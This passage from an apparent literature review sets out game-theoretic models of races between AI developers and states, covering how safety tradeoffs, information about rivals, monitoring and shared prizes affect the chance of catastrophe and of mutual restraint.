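or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e. If the teams are exactly level, they undercut each other all the way to zero and a disaster is certain.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, both teams do worse than they could have, but here neither has a dominant strategy, because each team's best level of safety depends on the other's. The result also needs two assumptions that a critic could question. The first is that a team cares who wins, since without enmity neither has a reason to hurry. The second is that each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports a weaker version of the second assumption with the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and so risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. It also notes that several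 leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

### What the rivals know

In the example, both teams knew the size of the lead. Armstrong and colleagues compared this with two other states of information, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which it doesn't know even that. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

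| | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know no capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Each team knows all of them | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The risk of disaster is lowest when no team knows anything about any team's capability, including its own. Each team then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), which is complete safety for the two-team case in the table.

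Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones take risks because they can't win otherwise. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which quickly becomes rare as μ rises. When teams also know each other's capabilities, a strong leader cuts safety too if it sees a strong rival just behind, and this happens more often than every team being weak. The order of the last two rows can reverse when skill matters little and enmity is low. For example, with two teams, μ at 1 and e at 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

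Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging teams to share information in that last situation and to keep it secret when skill or enmity is high, though they warned that secrecy could undermine trust. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the state of complete ignorance, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A field leaves that state as it learns what works, so in this model the danger can grow as teams get closer to building AI.

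The case for secrecy depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model, two states race for a dangerous military technology, and a state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, the earlier result.

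If luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners, so it takes more precautions. Luck also affects whether openness makes the race safer. States compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but cut more corners when they discover that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the reduction in competition is the larger effect unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities if decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and safer for each to know only its own if m is higher. They therefore recommend revealing capabilities except where a small lead almost guarantees victory.

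They illustrated this with history. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Eisenhower administration learned how close the race was and hurried its own satellite programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. But these cases show whether governments sped up, and little about how careful they were. A better example is the Manhattan Project, where Edward Teller realised in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Even in the middle of a war, his colleagues checked the risk before testing the bomb. They calculated that ignition was improbable, though some still worried about it at the test three years later.

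Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the eventual loser runs dangerous tests of its own. Precautions still slow each state down, but now protect it from only part of the danger, so each state takes fewer of them. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's and e is 0.6, each state's safety is 30% lower when nobody knows any state's capabilities.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that immediately publish every finding about capabilities, rather than only revealing how far they have got. No company can then get ahead. Each company's research also moves all the others forward, so it has to take into account all the danger its work adds. In the model, the companies slow down as much as they would under a rule binding them all. Gan concedes that real publication falls short of this because it comes late, leaves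 some research private and reaches foreign rivals. Gan also reports a result by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slowdown that lets safety work keep up. Both results count against keeping teams' knowledge secret.

### The follower's gamble

In the basic model, the leader has to take risks because the follower threatens to cut corners, but the follower never builds the technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) allows the follower to deploy the technology and cause the disaster itself.

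In the model, two states learn about the technology by chance, moving through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version it knows how to build. The most powerful version is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster, because the state understands it least. At the third level, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it with no risk. A state's payoff falls by e if it loses the race, and both states' payoffs fall by 1 if there is a disaster.

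Suppose the leader is at the second level and the follower at the first. The follower can deploy only at the limit of its knowledge, which is dangerous. If it waits until it catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful that it understands better. A follower waits if it has little enmity or if its technology would probably fail. But if enmity is high and the technology has a decent chance of working, the follower deploys at once. In that case the race is more dangerous when one state is a step behind than when the two are tied, whereas in the basic model a wider lead always means more safety. The results differ because this model assumes that a follower can act on its own and that waiting would make deployment safer.

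In the same model, safety research can raise the overall chance of disaster. In one example, with e at 0.3 and the follower one level behind, both states deploy the most powerful version they can if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the follower holds back. Above 20%, the leader holds back too. If an improvement cut the risk from 21% to 16%, both states would therefore deploy a version that neither would have deployed before, and the overall chance of disaster would rise. Stafford and colleagues calculated these risks for the least dangerous equilibrium, so the states could end up in a more dangerous one.

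They suggested that researchers sometimes wait until a safety improvement for the most powerful weapons is large before sharing it, or work instead on making a less powerful version safe. Their model also implies that other countries could reduce the danger by helping the follower catch up, or by helping the leader so much that the follower gives up. But they warned against applying this result too broadly, and thought that institutions to build trust between the rivals might work better. In their model, lower enmity never increases the risk.

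### Short races and long ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) found in *To regulate or not* that whether a government should require precautions depends on how long the race will last. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy the strategies that have earned the most. In their model, developers compete in pairs. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some play tit for tat. Taking precautions reduces what a developer earns in every round. Developers that skip them work v times as fast, but each has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

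In a short race, the final prize, B, matters far more than anything developers earn on the way. If careful developers need W rounds to finish, two of them earn B/(2W) each per round. Two careless ones finish sooner and earn vB/(2W) each, which they keep with probability 1 − p. Both do better by being careful if

p > 1 − 1/v.

But a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, so carelessness can spread even when this condition holds. Against one opponent of each type, a careful developer earns B/(2W) in total and a careless one earns (1 − p) × 3vB/(2W). Care spreads only if

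p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If careless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers become careful without regulation because they fear losing everything. Between the thresholds, they would all be better off being careful but end up careless, so a regulator can help. Below 33%, Han and colleagues thought that regulation would do harm, since developers gain more from getting the prize early than they lose from setbacks. Regulation helps over a wider range when each race has more than two developers.

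In a long race, the final prize is too distant to matter, and developers depend on what they earn from selling products in each round. Suppose the market is worth 4 per round, precautions cost 1, and a careless developer has an even chance in each round of being exposed and earning nothing. Two careful developers earn 1 each. Two careless ones average 1.5 each before setbacks, so they would earn more than the careful pair if the chance of a setback, p, were below a third. Yet developers come to adopt precautions whatever the value of p, because careless ones lose too much business when customers find out. When p is below a third, the paper therefore recommends less monitoring and more encouragement of risk.

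This advice depends heavily on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues measured social welfare by the developers' average earnings. The thresholds for short races stayed the same when they also studied setbacks that hurt a developer's competitors. But the average leaves out bystanders injured by a carelessly made product. Their warning against overregulation therefore applies to technologies whose failures mostly hurt the firms that make them, not to the kind that worried Armstrong and colleagues.

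### More developers, or more computing power

In the basic model, adding teams raises the risk whenever the teams know either everything or nothing about capabilities. Adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to just over 1% with five. Armstrong and colleagues thought this exception was too narrow to act on and recommended encouraging teams to merge.

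*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically or militarily important tasks. In the model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

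Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects a net loss from achieving AGI. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose that winning without a catastrophe is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, that every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe, and that the probability of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. The expected value of winning is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. The expected value of losing to a rival is −0.4 × 20 = −8, so a firm that can't stop its rival is better off by 6 if it wins.

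That margin stays at 6 if the catastrophe causes a loss of 2,000 instead of 20. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) generalizes this point. A shared loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so increasing it deters no one. The loss cancels exactly only if a firm's own haste adds nothing to the danger. If haste does add to the danger, a worse catastrophe gives the firm some reason to slow down.

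Gan tried to measure how much of the racing comes from the prize for being first and how much from each company bearing only part of the danger it creates. In the main scenario, three companies get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%. The prize accounts for about 65% of this difference in risk, or 44% if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%. These figures should not be read as a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that companies would choose that speed.

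Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues concluded that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public AGI project can each help in some markets. They expect that if one firm credibly commits to going slowly, its rivals will slow down too. Gan is less hopeful about one company acting alone, because its rivals would slow down only partially and most of the benefit requires a rule that binds every company.

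Limits on resources are the most doubtful item on the list. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because firms spend some of the extra on precautions, but more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked the same question about the price of compute, the computing power that developers buy to build AI. In their model, developers split compute between performance and safety. Let β measure how fast performance grows with the compute spent on it, α how fast safety grows with the compute spent on it, and θ how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. If a developer doubles its compute and keeps the same split, the odds that it avoids a disaster change by a factor of

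2^(α − θβ).

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer starts with odds of 4 to 1, an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. Doubling its compute lowers that chance to 77% if θ is 1.5, but raises it to 83% if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many sets of numbers and found that, for identical developers, more expensive compute makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β. They did not prove this in general. θ could even be negative where customers insist on safety, as they probably would with self-driving cars, and then competition gives developers little reason to cut safety.

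They also studied subsidies for a single developer. A large enough subsidy makes disaster as unlikely as one likes, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer is free to be careful. This assumes that the favoured developer has no reason to hurry once its rivals can't compete. Smaller subsidies can raise the risk, even when they go to the developer that fears a disaster more, because its less worried rival responds by cutting safety. In many cases, subsidising the rival would have been safer.

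### One decision, several answers

In the basic model, a government that gives cheap compute to the developer in second place makes disaster more likely. If the compute shrinks the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 with e at 0.6, the leader's safety falls from one half to one sixth, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 83%. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, the same help could reduce the danger if the follower is hostile and capable enough to take dangerous risks to catch up. Jensen and colleagues would subsidise the more productive developer, or neither, if powerful systems are much harder to make safe. If they aren't, helping the less productive one can be better.

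An official would need to know whether the follower can cause a disaster before it wins, how hostile it is, and the value of θ. But modellers choose the level of enmity themselves, and Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety grows with compute than on how performance does. An official who already favours one of these policies can find a model to support it, so the literature is well suited to symbolic use.

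The modellers who include enmity all want to reduce it, but officials could think of that without a model. A decision to withhold a modest safety improvement, for fear that it would lead rivals to deploy a technology they had chosen not to deploy, would be clearer evidence that the models had influenced policy.

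## When do AI race models predict restraint?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that a race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma only if a head start is worth more than the danger it creates. If the danger is larger, the race is a coordination game, and two rivals can both hold back without the threat of a penalty. Several models from 2026 also give conditions for restraint, but they differ on how stable it would be.

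### RAND's threshold

In the model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and it gets A while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls below one half, to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected loss from a catastrophe such as losing control of the AGI. For example, a 10% chance of a disaster that would reduce each country's payoff by 100 makes c equal to 10.

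Suppose the rival stays at the baseline. A country that does the same expects 0.5A + 0.5B, and one that accelerates expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Accelerating is therefore better if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is the value of a head start, which is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the first-mover advantage. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and winning is worth 80 more than losing, so the head start is worth 16. If c is 10, the race is a prisoner's dilemma:

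| c = 10 | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **Accelerate** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

If c is 20, it is a coordination game:

| c = 20 | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 60, 60 | 24, 56 |
| **Accelerate** | 56, 24 | 40, 40 |

Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both tables. Against a rival that accelerates, a country gets 60 − c by accelerating too and 44 − c by staying at the baseline. Accelerating is better by 16 however large c is, because in this model one country's acceleration is enough to create the full risk, and the other can't reduce it by holding back.

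A higher risk still favors restraint in this model, because a country needs less confidence that its rival will hold back. If the rival holds back, a country gains c − 16 by also holding back. If the rival accelerates, the country loses 16 by holding back. Restraint therefore has the higher expected payoff when the probability that the rival will hold back is greater than 16/c. This threshold is 80% when c is 20 and 16% when c is 100.

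The result changes if two accelerators are riskier than one, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues list among the limits of their model. Suppose the second accelerator adds 20 to the cost. With c at 10, two accelerators get 30 each, while a country that holds back against an accelerator gets 34, so the game becomes chicken. With c at 20, two accelerators get 20 each, while the country that holds back gets 24. Restraint is then the dominant strategy, and neither country races. In their appendix, Abraham and colleagues call chicken generally unrealistic for AGI because it would require slower development to improve a country's chance of coming first. But that requirement follows from their fixed cost, and a modest extra danger from the second accelerator is enough to produce chicken without it.

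The model also assumes that both countries assess the risk the same way. If one puts c at 10 and the other at 20, accelerating is the dominant strategy for the first. The second would prefer that both hold back, but if it knows what the first believes, it will accelerate too.

### The race in many rounds

The usual theory of repeated games doesn't fit AGI well, because the game ends when someone wins. Abraham and colleagues therefore let the countries choose again in every round, with a probability p that AGI does not arrive in that round. Suppose both follow grim trigger, the strategy of permanent retaliation. A country that breaks the agreement has a head start for only one round. If AGI doesn't arrive in that round, its rival accelerates too, and the country has lost its head start but still faces the danger. If nothing else of value happens before AGI arrives, restraint holds when

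c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

If c is 10 and the other numbers stay the same, p must be above 0.375, so two countries that would race in the one-round game can hold back as long as the chance of AGI in any one round is below 62.5%.

This assumes that each country sees at once when the other cheats. If cheating stays hidden for k rounds, the cheater benefits from its head start with probability 1 − pᵏ, the chance that AGI arrives before anyone notices. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round (p = 0.9), the agreement survives if cheating is detected within nine rounds, but not if detection takes ten. If cheating would never be detected, the countries are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

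Countries also earn something from ordinary progress in AI along the way. Let C be what each earns per round if both hold back, D what each earns if both accelerate, and F what a lone accelerator earns. The condition becomes

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

When AGI is far off, p is close to 1 and the term with C − D outweighs the others. Restraint then lasts if both countries earn more by developing carefully than by racing. If racing instead gives both countries better products and higher profits, a distant AGI makes restraint harder, because they must give up those profits for many rounds to avoid a danger they face only once.

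### A moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh assume that competitors earn more when both advance, and ask whether they would still slow down. The paper appeared in September 2026, as the heads of leading AI companies were calling for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The model has two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold marks the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g, less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. The firms care only about those profits, and would find it easier to slow down if they also cared about harm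 to everyone else.

A firm's profits grow at rate α when it advances at full speed, and shrink at rate β when its rival does, with α greater than β. In the simplest case, the rate at which disasters strike above the threshold is a constant, λ. If two firms start level at the threshold and race, their profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes. If they pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) without danger. Both prefer pacing if

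λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

Below this value, no agreement or threat can sustain permanent pacing, because a firm can always get at least the value of a race by racing.

Racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium if λ exceeds a second cutoff, (1 − g)α. Suppose one firm is ahead and its rival always races. Since only the more advanced firm's position matters, the leader can remove the danger for a while by slowing down to the speed of the threshold. This costs it (1 − g)α in profit growth and saves it λ, so it slows down if λ is greater.

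For example, suppose that full speed adds 30% a year to a firm's own profits and takes 20% a year from its rival's, and that the safety threshold rises half as fast as the firms can. The cutoffs for risk are then 5% and 15% a year. Below 5%, the firms race. Between 5% and 15%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in RAND's coordination game. Above 15%, only pacing is an equilibrium. RAND's model has no region where only pacing is an equilibrium, because there a country that holds back alone never reduces the danger. These three regions apply to firms whose speed depends only on where they and the threshold currently stand. If firms can also respond to each other's past conduct, the threat of a race can sustain pacing in the middle region too. But at high risk, Fudenberg and Koh can then only limit the probability of disaster, not rule out every form of racing.

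Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs because it reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing. If the threshold rises at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs fall to 2% and 6%. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, a safety improvement could tempt rivals to deploy a technology they would otherwise have left alone. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can stay safe by following the threshold, while Stafford and colleagues' states choose among risky versions of a technology.

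Pacing also has to begin early. A firm above the threshold is in danger even while it pauses, because its existing systems remain unsafe until the threshold catches up. Suppose growth rates are as in the example, the risk is 10% a year and profits are discounted at 20% a year. Two equally advanced firms that have raced for more than about 2.3 years beyond the threshold will then never stop. They would be willing to pace at the threshold, but waiting for safety work to catch up is no longer worthwhile for them.

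### What rivals can see

So far each firm has been able to see how advanced the other is, but AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore let each firm see its rival's capabilities only after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. In the same example, pacing can survive a delay of up to about four years if the risk is 10% a year, but only about eight months if it is 6%. Above 15%, pacing can survive any delay. But with any delay at all, both firms racing is also an equilibrium, even at the highest risk, under a weaker definition that doesn't test how firms would behave in every possible situation.

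Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by admitting outside evaluators such as the AI testing organisation METR. Their model may understate the case for doing so because it assumes that an AI system creates neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. If undeployed systems can cause a disaster, a firm's secret progress could be dangerous before its rival knows to respond.

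This seems to contradict the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which secrecy can make a race safer. In those models, each side chooses how careful to be only once, so a side that learns its rival is close has a reason to cut corners and cannot respond later. When rivals can keep adjusting, information also lets each make its restraint depend on the other's. A government deciding whether to publish a laboratory's capabilities would need to know whether the rivals can keep adjusting.

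Greater openness can have drawbacks even when rivals can respond. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never start again, and that danger comes from developing the technology rather than from having it. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends before it goes too far. This is because, at some level of capability, the danger of going on outweighs the profit even for a firm whose rival has stopped, so each firm knows that if it stops there, its rival will follow. If firms learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

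An extension of the model adds uncertainty about whether the rival is a rational firm or one that will never stop. In this setting, each rational firm would prefer to stop immediately if the other did. When firms have little trust that their rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race forever. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, somewhat faster detection that a rival has stopped can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, because each firm then prefers to wait for the other to stop first. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium. A partial improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than no improvement, which is a problem for governments that expect to build an inspection system in stages.

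### A moratorium out of self-interest

Governments have also heard proposals to halt work on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Critics usually reply that each state would do better to continue whatever its rivals did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this reply with a model in which two states each choose to pause or race. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on this work.

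If there is no catastrophe, the winning state gets a payoff of 1 and the losing state gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If there is one, both states lose C, which can be greater than 1. A system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if a racing state builds it, and no chance if a pausing state does. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% figure after reviewing surveys of AI researchers. Racing against a state that pauses improves a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on how much luck can help the weaker side win.

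In one case that Roussel and colleagues plotted, two equally capable states compete for a winner-takes-all prize (W = 1) with little room for luck. A state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time. It expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) from racing and 0.5 from pausing, so it pauses if C is at least 1.6. Against a racing rival, it pauses only if C is at least 8.9. Both states therefore race when C is below 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does when C is above 8.9. Between those values, both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other.

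These are the same three regions as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and for a similar reason. A pausing state that wins causes no catastrophe, so pausing makes the world somewhat safer even when the rival races. RAND's numbers give the same pattern if countries suffer the loss c only when an accelerating country wins. A lone accelerator's expected loss is then 0.7c, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma until c reaches about 23. Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium until c reaches about 53, above which both countries hold back.

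A lead makes a moratorium harder to agree on. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. It gains little by racing against a pausing rival. The laggard, with little to lose, will pause only if C is at least 3.6, compared with 1.6 when the states are equal. If C is 2.5, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". If C is 5, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard pauses too. The usual warning that a careful leader will lose its lead to a reckless rival therefore applies only within a limited range of C.

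A pause is easier when luck plays a larger part in who wins, because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning. Doubling Roussel and colleagues' measure of technological uncertainty lowers the two thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

The "moratorium" in this model is odd because, if both states pause, one of them still wins the race safely and collects the prize. The model therefore compares a fast race with a slow and perfectly safe one. Under a real prohibition, nobody would get superintelligence while it lasted, and states that expected great benefits would count the delay as a loss. They would also have to consider what happens when the prohibition ends. Roussel and colleagues argue from open letters, polls and government summits since 2023 that states may be moving towards the conditions for a pause. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language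 account of the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether those conditions already hold as a separate question.

### A region of ruinous haste

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It models the end of a race, when both players could deploy AGI and must decide whether to go first. Because a shared loss cancels out of that decision, in a range of situations each player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

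Let V be the value of a safe AGI to whoever deploys it, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, and L the loss to each player if it isn't. The winner takes everything. The leader expects πV − (1 − π)L − I, and the follower expects −(1 − π)L. It is better to lead than to follow as soon as V is greater than I/π. But deployment is worth more than nothing to the leader only if V is greater than

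[I + (1 − π)L]/π.

If I is 10, π is 60% and L is 50, these thresholds are about 17 and 50. If AGI is worth 30, the leader expects to lose 12 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each hurries to be first. Doubling L to 100 raises the second threshold to 83 but leaves the first at 17. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't delay anyone, but it widens what the paper calls the "suicide region", the range of AGI values at which both sides hurry even though both expect a loss.

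A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it believes that its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance, the lowest value of AGI at which it deploys falls from 17 to about 8. If L is 100, it deploys however little AGI is worth, because it sees going first as a way to protect everyone. In this case, greater fear of catastrophe speeds up the race, and if each player believes it is the safer one, both will hurry.

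The paper says that RAND's model describes the choice before a race begins, while its own preemption model describes a race already under way. The two models are more similar than this suggests, because c also cancels out of RAND's model once the rival accelerates. But in RAND's coordination game both countries can still hold back, because each allows for the possibility that the other will. In the preemption model, a player that waits lets its rival deploy an equally unsafe system at the same moment. If both waited until the chance of safety reached 90%, an AGI worth 30 would give the leader a gain of 12 instead of a loss of 12, and the follower would expect to lose only 5. The preemption model shows why two players may fail to wait, but it assumes that one player's delay can't lead the other to delay.

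The paper proposes two changes to the payoffs. The first is a private penalty, which a player would post in advance as collateral and forfeit if it deployed without independent safety certification. The penalty must be 2L to make a player wait as long as is best for both players together, because each of the two loses L in a catastrophe. No player could post that much collateral against global ruin, so the penalty works best for disasters that a society could survive. The second change is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 40% of the value of a safe AGI would raise the deployment threshold from 17 to 83, which is also the best threshold for the two players together. The necessary share grows with L.

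In this model, monitoring alone has mixed effects. A leader that knows its rival is years behind can wait. But a laggard may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything if it learns that its rival is about to deploy. The paper therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the same winner-takes-all prize and conclude that states should cooperate. They dispute the argument that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. That argument rests on two assumptions: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument and say that these assumptions make a race self-defeating.

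First, a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack the rival's project before it succeeds, perhaps by striking data centres or chip factories. The United States could avoid this danger only if its adversaries didn't understand what was at stake, if it could keep an enormous project secret, or if its adversaries thought they could win the race themselves. The first possibility contradicts the assumption that states are well informed, and the last means that American victory is uncertain. Second, a system able to overpower a nuclear state would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. It would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, which is also when its makers would find it hardest to control. Third, a few people inside the winning country would hold unprecedented power over everyone else, which could end the liberal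 democracy the race was meant to defend.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for the coordination game. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. They infer that inspections can be far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race.

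This inference needs another condition, because the trust required also depends on how much better mutual restraint is than racing *alone*. If a lone racer got 9.5 instead of 2, the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race would be unchanged, but a state would need to be 67% sure that its rival would hold back. The three dangers in Katzke and Futerman's argument also threaten a state that races alone, which would lower its payoff. But advocates of an American project believe that it could manage those dangers well enough to make a lone lead the best outcome, so they would assign different payoffs.

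Another example in the same paper shows how much the prediction depends on the assumed probabilities. The United States thinks that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States doesn't. It considers losing control and a Chinese victory equally bad. Katzke and Futerman accept that it would build. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too, so inspectors would have to be very good. If war and domestic upheaval raised the danger of building from 10% to 50%, it would need to be only 50% sure of Chinese restraint.

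How bad the third danger seems also depends on who makes the decision. Citizens may regard the concentration of power as a disaster, but the officials who expect to hold that power may not. A model with a single payoff for "the United States" can't represent this difference.

Katzke and Futerman are more convincing when they distinguish a ban on superintelligence from arms control for AI in general. Inspectors can't easily separate military from civilian uses of ordinary AI, and close inspection could expose other secrets. A superintelligence project would be easier to recognise if it required the very largest data centres, and nobody's economy would yet depend on its product. They acknowledge that such a project would be harder to recognise if developers learned to spread the work over many sites or needed much less computing power.

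### Risk, prize and visibility

The models disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what one side can achieve by slowing down alone. With the numbers used above, and equal players in the moratorium model:

| Model | Effect on the danger if one side slows while the other races | Restraint is an equilibrium if | Racing is an equilibrium if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues, one round | None | c is above 16 | Always |
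| Roussel and colleagues | Falls somewhat | C is above 1.6 | C is below 8.9 |
| Fudenberg and Koh, September model | Disappears while the slower side leads | Risk is above 5% a year | Risk is below 15% a year |
| *Strategic Preemption* | None | AGI is worth less than 17 | AGI is worth more than 17 |

In the first three models, players hold back only if they believe the risk is high enough, whatever the actual risk. Players who think their own conduct doesn't affect the probability of a catastrophe have no reason to slow down, however terrible they think it would be. Those who think only their rival's system is dangerous have a reason to speed up. Scientific evidence that both sides accept could therefore encourage more restraint than warnings that each side applies only to the other.

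A smaller prize for winning usually makes restraint easier. If the loser in RAND's example got 60 instead of 20, a head start would be worth only 8, and a risk of 10 would be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. In the moratorium model, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the harm a catastrophe must do before equal states can agree to pause. Fudenberg and Koh's September model is a partial exception. If firms do more damage to each other's profits, they gain less from racing together, so they can sustain pacing at a lower risk. But each firm also gains more from a secret lead, which makes the agreement more vulnerable to cheating.

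Being able to see what the other side is doing matters most in the middle range of risk, where both sides prefer restraint but would race if they expected the other to. At lower risk, inspectors would only confirm that both sides are racing. In the middle range, an agreement depends on detecting cheating before the cheater gains a lasting lead, so slow inspections may fail even if they eventually catch every violation.

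## Do people and governments have the preferences the models give them?

The predictions of race models depend on how much the rivals want to win, mind losing and fear a catastrophe. Modellers usually assume these values. A few researchers have tried to check them by asking politicians how they rank the possible outcomes, or by paying people to compete in simulated races and observing what they do.

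### What the senators said

In the early 1980s the usual game-theoretic model of the nuclear arms race was a prisoner's dilemma in which both superpowers had the same preferences. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, compared this model with a survey of the US Senate and answers from people who stood in for the Soviet political elite. He also reviewed public statements by American and Soviet politicians.

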